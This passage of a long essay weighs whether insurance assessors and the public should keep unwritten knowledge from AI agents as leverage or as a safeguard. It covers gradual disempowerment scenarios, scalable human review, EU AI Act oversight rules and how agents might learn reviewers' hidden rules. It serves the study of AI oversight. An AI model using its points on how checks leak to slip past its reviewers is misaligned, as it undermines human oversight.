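Secrecy can also allow more errors than the assessors will catch. Suppose the agents wrongly pay 100 bad claims a day, and one unwritten rule would identify 40 of them. The agents can stop all 40 if the assessors put the rule in the manual. If the assessors instead keep it to themselves and read claims at random, they will find about two. They could do better by searching the files for claims that fit the rule, but the agents could learn the rule from those searches.

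On these numbers, keeping the rule secret is worthwhile only if it prevents about 38 bad payments a day in some other way. It might do so if fraudsters, or the agents themselves, would learn to get around a written rule. Even then, the assessors would have to look for bad claims and report what they found. If they keep the rule secret only so that the company can't replace them, the secrecy protects their jobs and leaves the agents unchecked.

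## Can being indispensable protect people from losing influence?

The maintenance workers in France's tobacco factories had influence because production stopped without them. Whole populations may have some of their influence for a similar reason. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers, so both have a reason to treat ordinary people tolerably well. That reason weakens if AI takes over the work. Some people hope to preserve it by keeping knowledge that AI doesn't have.

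### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI turns on them and nobody misuses one, the causes in most accounts of AI catastrophe. It observes that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

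In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies sell coffee because workers have wages to spend on it. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The change could be hard to see coming, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

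States would similarly depend less on people. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need for a productive population, and one with automated police doesn't run the risk of officers refusing orders. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

Each loss also makes the others harder to repair. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government for money, and it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. In their milder scenario, people live comfortably but can't steer the economy or the state. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

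People can lose influence without any AI seeking power. This can happen if managers and officials keep choosing the cheaper or better option, and those who refuse lose out to rivals.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument by analogy with oil. People in countries with abundant natural resources are often poor and badly governed, partly because their rulers can get rich without educating or employing many of them. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies a stronger form of the same incentive, since oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

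Drago and Laine's own examples suggest that people tend to lose influence over a government that doesn't need their work, but that there are important exceptions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Norway did well because it had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. However, Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat against a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

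### The case for staying needed

If people have influence because institutions need them, one way to protect that influence is to make sure institutions keep needing them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, call tacit knowledge "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance". By tacit knowledge they mean anything one person can see and society as a whole can't, including secrets, local facts and skills that nobody can put into words. Following Hayek, they argue that a central AI planner would need enormous amounts of this knowledge, and that collecting it would take cameras on every corner and a spy in every café.

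They propose training each AI system on one person's knowledge and aligning it to that person. The AI would do more and more of the work, but the person would direct it and keep the income. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that individuals and small businesses should collect their own data and protect it from centralised AI, for example through deliberate obfuscation or by keeping it off the public internet while it is still useful. This is about as close as anyone comes to proposing reserved knowledge as a source of bargaining power for the general public.

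Drago also has a commercial interest in the idea. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) introduces Drago as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, whose website offers "AI that makes you irreplaceable". This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but "irreplaceable" is an advertising claim. Drago and Laine's essays present no trial in which a personal AI protected anyone's job or income.

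For historical support, they cite the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argued that large official schemes often fail because planners simplify what they can't record, and that formal rules work only because people on the ground quietly fill the gaps. His examples include Parisian taxi drivers who protested by obeying every traffic regulation, which brought the city to a halt. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), he described people in the hills of Southeast Asia who stayed out of reach of lowland states by moving often, living in scattered groups and growing root crops that were hard for tax collectors to find.

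These arguments make a serious case for keeping some knowledge only with people. People could start doing this today, without waiting for a law or for engineers to solve alignment. Even a temporary advantage might help. Drago and Laine want people to work alongside AI to lengthen the period in which institutions still need them, so that voters have time to react and more people can acquire a stake in the AI economy.

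But Scott's two books describe different kinds of protection. The taxi drivers had leverage because Paris needed them, while the hill peoples were safe because they were hard to rule, whether or not anyone needed them. An institution may be unable to control someone it can't easily understand, but that gives it no reason to feed or employ her. This protection also depends on technology. Scott wrote that his account of the hills largely stopped applying after 1945, when states had all-weather roads, aircraft and telephones.

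### Scarce knowledge and stopped work

When someone leaves, the employer's total loss depends on how much it loses each day and how long it takes to find a substitute. Three cases at the insurer, with invented figures, show how the two combine.

| Who leaves | Loss per day | Days until replaced | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A technician without whom the agents stop** | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
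| **An assessor with a private rule that takes a year to work out** | $5,000 | 365 | $1,825,000 |
| **An assessor with a private rule that takes a week to work out** | $5,000 | 7 | $35,000 |

Knowledge can give someone leverage even if output continues without them. The assessor with the well-hidden rule has more leverage than the technician, although the company barely notices when she misses a day. But she loses nearly all of that leverage if the agents can infer the rule from her past decisions within a week.

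People who can stop output have leverage because the company loses a lot each day it is stopped. In the model in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), productivity is particularly sensitive to thinly staffed tasks that create bottlenecks. A few people at such a bottleneck could therefore have leverage far out of proportion to their number. They would also be an obvious target for automation, since the company would gain the most by no longer needing them.

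Leverage doesn't always require scarce knowledge, either. The taxi drivers' protest didn't depend on anything secret, and any one of the drivers could have replaced any other. They could stop the traffic because they acted together and the city had no other drivers ready. People with ordinary skills have to organise to exert pressure, whereas a few people with scarce knowledge can do it alone. In both cases the pressure lasts only until someone or something else can do the work. A city full of self-driving taxis, for example, could ignore the drivers' protest.

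### Twelve experts and everyone else

The knowledge that gives people the most bargaining power is usually held by only a few, so it is a poor way to protect a whole population. Drago and Laine cite a historical parallel from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but the metal was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power spread out. The private rules of the twelve assessors are scarce, like bronze. The assessors may get good terms by holding them, but that doesn't help the 488 colleagues the insurer no longer employs, or its claimants.

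Drago and Laine argue that even if only a small fraction of people can still contribute to the economy, states and companies will invest in the population to find and develop those few. This may be true as long as nobody can tell in advance which children will turn out to be exceptional. But their argument gives a government no economic reason to look after adults it knows are not exceptional, or anyone in old age.

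Oil states are also evidence against the idea that being indispensable protects people from losing influence. They need engineers and administrators, but by Drago and Laine's own account, many of them invest only as much as it takes to get the oil to port. Needing a few people hasn't reliably led these governments to care for the rest.

The more democratic version of the proposal relies on valuable knowledge that perhaps everyone has, such as what kind of café their street lacks. Hayek described this kind of dispersed local knowledge. But most of these facts are worth little individually, and neighbours know many of the same ones. An AI company can buy the answer from whichever resident will sell it for the least, so a resident gains nothing by withholding it unless most of the street does the same.

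### Rivals who keep nothing back

Suppose the insurer lets its assessors keep their best rule out of the manual. In the earlier example, this let through about 38 bad payments a day that the agents could have stopped. If each costs $5,000, the company loses $190,000 a day, or $19 for every claim it handles. A competitor that writes the rule down can charge lower premiums, and the first insurer will have to follow or lose customers.

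Companies are also hearing advice to do the opposite of what the assessors want. The consultancy EY's *Why implicit intelligence is AI’s next frontier* says organisations that capture how their people make judgments will gain a lasting advantage. The market research firm IDC (2026) recommends using feedback and human review so that tacit knowledge can "gradually surface and be encoded over time". Both sell services to businesses, so their advice is weak evidence that capturing this knowledge benefits companies. But it does suggest that employers who let workers keep some knowledge to themselves will face competitors who try to record it.

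Countries face the same pressure over a longer period. If two economies start equal, and one grows by 3% a year because it limits automation while the other grows by 5%, the second will be 78% larger after thirty years. The second country could spend the difference on weapons, research or buying the first country's companies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. The more value countries give up by limiting AI, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits, and the countries that refuse to give up anything may end up the most powerful.

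Competition won't eliminate every reserve. If assessors use their private knowledge to catch fraud that a rival's agents miss, their insurer gains by keeping them, at least until the rival finds another way to catch it. A regulator could also impose the same rule on every insurer in the country, so none could undercut the others by breaking it. Competition most threatens reserves that protect workers without improving the result, which are the kind a purely defensive strategy would produce.

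### An AI trained on one person

A personal AI would change the assessors' position considerably. Suppose one of them trains a model on everything she knows about bad claims and keeps it off the company's servers. She can read 48 claims a day, but her model could read all 10,000 and flag the suspicious ones for her to examine. This would make her a much better checker than secrecy alone would.

But by the definition used so far, her knowledge is no longer reserved, because an AI system now has it. She has kept it only from the company's AI, and that may not last. The company's agents can learn from every claim her model flags, and her model would flag claims far faster than she could. Workshop Labs says its product learns from a user's emails, documents and calendar. An employer usually has its own copies of the work emails and documents, and could train a similar model on them without her.

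Once the model works, the company also needs the model more than it needs her. If she owns it, she can charge for its use, but her income then depends on courts enforcing her property rights and on nobody else offering a cheaper equivalent. Drago and Laine seem to accept this, since they expect the human role to move towards delegating, owning and deciding what matters. Their proposal therefore starts with people being needed for what they know, but ends up relying on property rights to protect them.

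A person would remain necessary to the extent that the model depends on her for current information. If she drives past a flooded street, that knowledge is valuable that morning, and she can sell a new observation every day. Her practised skill is less secure, because if the model does the assessing, she may lose the ability to do it herself. She would then be a poor fallback if the model failed.

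### Would everyone lose influence?

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues' paper mostly accept that ordinary people could lose influence, but disagree about whether everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes posted in response to the paper, argues that people will still own capital after they stop earning wages. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. The result could be extreme inequality, with most people powerless and a small elite firmly in charge.

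The notes also question how the elite would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If engineers have solved alignment, these people can ask honest and extremely capable AI advisers whether their rivalry is about to ruin them all, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the total disempowerment of humanity after alignment is solved at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes make clear that this is one person's guess, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. It also implies that some of the effort might be better spent on preventing coups and misalignment.

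Reserved knowledge looks weaker against these other threats. An elite that owns the AI can outlast a few experts' refusal to share their rules, and a misaligned AI isn't working toward what would be good for the company. Keeping soldiers and officials who can refuse an order would probably help more against a coup. The leader needs them to act, so their refusal matters even if they know nothing the leader doesn't.

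Owning capital may protect people less than assumed in the notes. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy had the land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution. Most of the new wealth still went to other people. The aristocrats had the wrong assets, which suggests that people who want to keep their position should own shares in AI and not just houses.

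In the comments on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Matthew Barnett uses the same aristocrats to make the opposite point. He writes that the aristocracy lost power as a class, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. People might likewise live well among more powerful AI systems by trading with them and relying on property law. AI systems may also have interests that matter morally, in which case a peaceful decline in human power could be a good outcome overall. Barnett adds that each of us is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet few of us live in fear, because the law protects us.

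Ian Turner replied that chimpanzees couldn't have drafted a law that kept humans out of their forests. Turner also asked what would happen if AI systems earned better returns than people. If AI systems started with 1% of all capital and grew it by 20% a year through reinvestment, while people's capital grew by 10%, the AI systems would own half of all capital after about 53 years without breaking any law. People could avoid this by having AI manage their money equally well, or by adopting Drago and Laine's proposal to ban AI systems from owning assets.

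Barnett's view deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many people would give up some influence for health and security. But it assumes that people lose influence peacefully and that the law still binds whoever becomes more powerful. Today's laws hold partly because the people who enforce them might need their protection one day. It isn't clear that AI systems would have the same reason to uphold them.

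Critics from sociology doubt that the decline would be so smooth. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that slows or reverses it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology has arrived. The petition against Meta's recording software is a small example. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Meta still needed most of the people who signed, and that protest will be less effective when companies don't need the protesters. This is probably the best reason to act early, while objectors still have leverage.

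### Influence that needs no secrets

A vote doesn't depend on what the voter knows or produces. Retired people in most democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to retire too. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. This is encouraging, but the comparison with AI has limits. Norway, for example, gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, so it still needs its citizens to work.

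Elections can also continue after they have stopped deciding much, because politicians may rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes requiring people to deliberate over some high-impact decisions even when this is inefficient, because a society that stops deliberating forgets how. This would keep people's skills in use by law, without anyone having to hide knowledge. In the paper's simulation, more conventional safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35, but these figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

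Ownership can be spread much more widely than expertise. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and a newborn has the same claim on it as a petroleum engineer. A similar fund holding shares in AI companies would give people a stake in the new source of wealth, which the aristocrats lacked. But people would also depend on whoever manages the fund, so they would still need votes and courts to hold the managers accountable.

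Societies could also build technology that makes people useful in new ways. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technological change: raising the productivity of labour, raising the productivity of capital, automating tasks, letting less expert people do expert work, and creating new tasks. They argue that only the last is unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for expertise that nobody had before. They think companies build too little of this technology, partly because of a widespread ideology in favour of automation.

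Historical evidence suggests that policy can help. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and others, which found that new kinds of work pay a premium because the expertise they need is scarce. Building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into better-paid and more skilled jobs. Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that "pro-worker AI" has no clear definition. It may be hard to tell in advance whether a tool will create tasks or remove them. The call-centre assistant did some of both, since it helped beginners and made the best workers' skill less distinctive.

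At the insurer, new work might mean investigating kinds of fraud that exist only because criminals now use AI. The first assessors to learn this would have a rare skill without keeping it secret, and they could teach it openly. Their advantage would last until the agents learned the work, so the assessors would have to keep finding new tasks faster than the agents could master them.

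## How does unwritten knowledge fail as a safeguard?

The assessors' private rules can fail as a safeguard even if the insurer's agents never learn them. The people who hold the rules may all leave, or the rules may be wrong. A claimant may ask for a reason that no assessor can put into words, and the number of claims may grow until a dozen people can read almost none of them. These problems affect unwritten judgment more than they affect a list of garages, which an assessor can lock in a drawer, or practised skill, which the company can teach openly.

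### When the holders leave

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

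Copying the atomic bomb was hard even while its original designers were alive. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, that Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all four years, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war.

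The United States later lost a smaller piece of this knowledge. Fogbank is the codename of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, the government made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of how. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration began refurbishing the warheads, almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems with Fogbank cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

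The surviving records helped but weren't enough. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a Los Alamos laboratory account in which staff used historical records to reconstruct the process and produced a purer material than before. The warheads needed an impurity found in the original material, so NNSA had to change the process to keep it in. The original workers may not have known the impurity mattered, in which case even a thorough interview before they retired would have missed it.

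Some doubt that lost knowledge was the real problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the GAO report as evidence of mismanagement, and an NNSA spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* denied that the department had lost crucial skills. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that production only needed more emphasis, and that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads.

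Much of the report supports them. NNSA opened its new Fogbank plant about a year late, a delay nearly the same length as the warhead's. It also moved money away from the pilot plant where staff could have practised, and did not start developing a substitute until 2007. NNSA eventually recovered the knowledge and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

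But the two explanations are compatible. The plant's delay did so much damage because staff needed that time to relearn the process. NNSA also planned badly partly because it overestimated how much it still knew. In 2000 it dropped the idea of a substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet its own review of an earlier warhead programme, quoted by GAO, had warned staff against reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again".

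NNSA knew what it was missing because it had warheads to fill. But if the insurer's last assessor retired without sharing a rule that nobody else knew, the company might notice only a slow rise in bad payments, or nothing at all.

Supporters of the reserve can reply that writing things down doesn't preserve a skill either. The Soviet designers had the description and still needed years of practice. This is a good reason to keep skilled people, especially as a fallback, but not to keep their notes out of the files. The NNSA staff would have been worse off without the records they had.

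An unwritten rule can disappear quickly as the people who know it leave. Suppose each of them has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, and the company replaces nobody. The chance that any one of them leaves within five years is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. If three people know the rule, the chance that all three leave within five years is 0.556³, or 17%. The last column of the table reuses the earlier assumption that each person who knows the rule independently has a 95% chance of keeping it from the agents.

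| People who know the rule | All gone within 5 years | All gone within 10 years | Rule stays secret from the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 56% | 80% | 95% |
| **3** | 17% | 52% | 86% |
| **12** | 0.1% | 7% | 54% |

Sharing the rule more widely makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to leak. The figures for loss are also too low for groups, because people don't leave independently. A round of redundancies or a good offer from a rival could remove half the team in a month.

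### Confident and wrong

An assessor can follow a rule for twenty years and teach it to her successor even if it was never true. Psychologists have compared this kind of expert judgment with simple formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and the experts have not done well.

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared statistical formulas with experts who weighed each case in their heads to predict, for example, who would succeed in training or reoffend on parole. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material,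 which is a reason to doubt an assessor who trusts what she hears in a claimant's voice.

Unwritten knowledge fails as a safeguard partly because experts judge the same case differently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit in which different employees of an insurance company assessed the same cases. When two claims adjusters valued the same claim, the typical gap was 43% of the average of their two figures. If one said $8,000, the other might say $12,400. For underwriters, who set premiums, the gap was 55%. Executives tend to expect a gap of about 10%.

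A machine that copies an inconsistent expert can be more accurate than the expert. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's own judgments, and the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. If the assessors are like Goldberg's clinicians, keeping their judgment from the agents could make the company's decisions less accurate, even on cases the assessors handle themselves.

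Intuition is much more reliable in some kinds of work than in others. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying its errors, while Gary Klein had studied experts who used it well, such as fire commanders. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the same signs keep meaning the same thing and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but stock pickers don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

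The assessors satisfy these conditions only in part. Honest burglary claims probably look much the same from year to year, but fraudsters change their methods. Feedback is a bigger problem. Suppose an assessor refuses ten suspicious claims a month, and six of them are honest. Two of the six claimants appeal and win, and the other four give up. She learns of only two mistakes, so she thinks she was right about eight of the ten claims, when she was right about four. More experience of this sort would make her more confident without improving her judgment.

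Unwritten judgment can also conceal prejudice. An assessor may distrust claimants who sound rehearsed, and people claiming in their second language may well rehearse before they call. If the rule were in the manual, a colleague might notice whom it hurts, but when it is only a feeling, even the assessor may not know what she is reacting to. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and bias. The swap test described earlier would show whether her verdicts contain information about fraud, but a rule that is informative on average can still be unfair to one group.

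Meehl himself gave the best reply to all this. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Nobody could write a formula that lists every such fact in advance. The emergency doctors who knew which patients took blood thinners were in a similar position.

People tend to see exceptions like Meehl's broken leg too often. A real exception of this kind is also a fact that someone can state and check. An assessor who says "that street was flooded this morning" is giving a reason, and she doesn't need a private rule to give it. Meehl's example therefore supports letting her overrule the agents, but it gives little support for relying on a feeling she can't explain.

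The agents may be biased too, especially if the company trained them on biased verdicts, and they would apply that bias to 10,000 claims a day, compared with an assessor's 48. But the company can test the agents for bias by running a thousand claims through them twice, changing only the claimant's name, and comparing the answers. An assessor would probably notice if the company tried this with her.

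### Reasons for the person refused

If an insurer refuses a burglary claim because the receipts are dated after the theft, the claimant can look for the right receipts, but she has nothing to answer if it refuses because an experienced assessor found her story too tidy. In that case, neither she nor a court could tell whether the assessor had a good reason, a bad one, or none. People are owed reasons for decisions like this partly so that they can contest them.

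Auditors also need reasons, so they can check whether the company treats similar claims alike. Gaube and colleagues distinguish among people who correct single outputs in real time, people who look across many decisions for problems such as declining accuracy or unfairness to a group, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. Unwritten judgment may help someone correct a single output, but people who look for patterns over weeks or months need a record of what the overseers did and why.

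The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the companies that develop them and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to make sure that overseers can understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

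Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. The law firm Steptoe explains that the amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Even then, the insurer might not be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling burglary claims.

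An organisation could comply with both articles while its overseers kept some rules of thumb to themselves. The articles call for competent people with real authority, and the logs they require record what the system did, not why a person overruled it. Private rules are harder to reconcile with Article 86, which covers most of the listed high-risk systems. When a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, the article entitles that person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If an assessor overruled an agent on a feeling, the company would have little to put in the explanation.

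The best defence of unwritten judgment is that no set of rules can cover every case. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that rules in practical fields generally have exceptions, and that recognising an exception takes more than applying another rule. In one of their examples, a targeting system correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target but misses that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, which might make a human hesitate to shoot. They argue that people can learn to notice what matters in such a situation even when they can't fully define "what matters".

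They also argue that if this ability could be codified, somebody would probably have built it into the machine already. But a machine may still be able to learn an ability that is hard to write down. The call-centre assistant picked up some of the best workers' habits from examples, without anyone codifying them. Wood and Rebera argue more convincingly that a machine can take over a person's tasks, but somebody is still responsible for the result.

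People can answer for a decision without a complete rulebook. A judge can explain why one tenant should keep her home without stating a rule for all tenants, and an assessor can explain a single refusal in the same way. So if rules can't cover every case, it is unreasonable to demand that every rule be written down in advance, but still reasonable to demand reasons in each case. Wood and Rebera themselves want institutional rules as a check, so that an officer whose intuition conflicts sharply with the rules has reason to reconsider.

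Even explaining individual decisions is a problem when knowledge is meant to stay with people. An assessor who explains her decisions well to claimants and auditors will soon have taught the AI agents most of what she was keeping from them.

### More claims than people can read

Explaining decisions also takes time. An assessor who needs ten minutes to read a claim properly might need fifteen to read it and write down reasons that would satisfy an auditor. At that rate, reviewing 5% of 10,000 daily claims, or 500 claims, takes 125 hours a day. Twelve assessors working eight hours each have only 96 hours, so the company would need sixteen. If the agents' output doubles, reviews would take 250 hours and the company would need 32 assessors.

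The company can set up more agents in minutes, but it has to train each new assessor. Suppose each of the twelve can train one recruit every two years, and nobody leaves. After two years there will be 24 people, with 192 hours a day in total. If the agents' output has doubled every year, they will be settling 40,000 claims a day, and reviewing 5% of those will take 500 hours. Recruits could start using a manual's rules in their first week, though the manual wouldn't make them experts. They can learn unwritten rules only by sitting beside someone who knows them, which leaves that person less time for reviewing.

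Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress run down and rest restores. An experienced commander uses less of it on a decision than a novice does. A commander who expects to run short should save what she has for the decisions that matter most and pass other tasks to subordinates or machines. They write that a nap is sometimes the right operational decision. By the same reasoning, the insurer's assessors shouldn't spend their days on 500 routine claims.

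Wood and Rebera give no way to measure how much judgment someone has left, so they rely on the commander's honesty and self-knowledge. People are poor at noticing their own decline, and a tired assessor may not realise that she should stop, even when others do.

Reviewers don't need to keep up with output if their job is only to estimate how often the agents go wrong. The precision of that estimate depends mainly on how many claims they read and hardly at all on what share of the total they read, so a sample of a given size works about as well for ten million claims a day as for 10,000. If each claim takes fifteen minutes, twelve assessors can review 384 randomly chosen claims a day, or 7,680 in twenty working days. If 1% of the agents' decisions are wrong, the assessors should find about 77 errors, and their estimate should be within roughly 0.2 percentage points of the true rate.

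Finding 77 errors does little for the other claimants, however. At 10,000 claims a day, the agents would make about 2,000 wrong decisions in those twenty days, and more than 1,900 would stand. At ten million claims a day, nearly two million wrong decisions would stand. A small team can therefore measure the error rate at almost any scale, but can correct only a tiny share of the errors by hand. To correct the rest, the company has to change the agents, which usually means telling them what the assessors found.

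Even measuring the error rate depends on the reviewers agreeing about what counts as an error. If each reviewer follows her own unwritten rules, and they differ as much as the claims adjusters in *Noise*, the estimated rate will depend partly on who read which claims.

### What cryptographers keep secret

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns the whole method, as long as the key stays secret. The key is a short piece of information that the sender and receiver share, and Kerckhoffs wanted them to be able to remember it without notes and change it at will.

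Many people have to know the method, so sooner or later one of them will lose it, sell it or get captured. An army whose security depends on a secret method then has to invent another and retrain everyone, whereas an army that has lost only a key can choose a new one the same day.

The assessors' private way of judging claims is a secret method in this sense. It took years to develop, several people know it, and they can't replace it if it leaks. The insurer could instead rely on something closer to a key, such as a list of claims drawn at random each morning for review. The agents could know everything about the procedure except which claims are on that day's list. If they wrongly paid 100 of the day's 10,000 claims, a draw of 384 would include at least one bad payment on about 98% of days. If the list leaked, the insurer would lose one day's check and draw another list. If the assessors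 instead always reviewed claims above $20,000 and relied on nobody finding out, a single leak would let the agents get any smaller claim wrong without being caught until the assessors changed the rule.

An assessor reveals a little of her rule every time she uses it, so her secret is even less secure than the comparison with ciphers suggests. With a good cipher, an enemy can collect thousands of messages and still not work out the key.

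A company can't publish its whole method for catching fraud, because fraudsters would adjust their claims to pass. But an organisation can write a rule down and still hide it from the people it is checking. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, keeps secret the formula it uses to score tax returns for audit. Because the formula is written down, authorised staff can test it, correct it and teach it to their successors.

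Kerckhoffs's principle is also about protecting messages, and it applies best to checking. It has little bearing on fallback, which never needed secrecy. Following it would work against bargaining power. If the company can draw a new list every morning, it can also give the list to somebody else, so holding it gives an assessor no leverage. A secret way of working might make her hard to replace, but only because the company would struggle to recover if she left.

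## What would a workable reserve look like?

An insurer that can replace a leaked review list in a morning still needs people who can judge the claims on it. Keeping that ability takes regular practice and a way to check whether the practice is working. Mitchell and colleagues list possible measures but ran no trials, so the evidence for each has to come from elsewhere. They present two as new and untested: tracking whether a reviewer asks for more evidence when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes smoother as its reviewer tires. Several of the others have some experimental support or a long history in other industries.

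### Working without the agents

The most direct way to keep assessors in practice is to have them settle some claims without the agents. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted skill at a manual approach better than total experience did. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

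Some regulators already require a minimum amount of recent practice. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

Nobody knows the right amount of practice for office work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted forgetting rates to four kinds of skill and found that the rates differed about 25-fold. But some of the rates are per week and others per session, and each is based on a single observed decline, one of which is the disputed decline in the Polish colonoscopy study. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between assisted and unaided work but does not test a schedule. An insurer would have to choose an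 amount and then measure whether it is enough.

The amount of practice should also be fixed in advance, because the case for practice looks weakest when the AI is working well. Gan and Gan simulate organisations whose staff find errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. In their simulations, a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

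| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest** | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| **Middle** | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| **Highest** | None | 99.3% | 21.5% |

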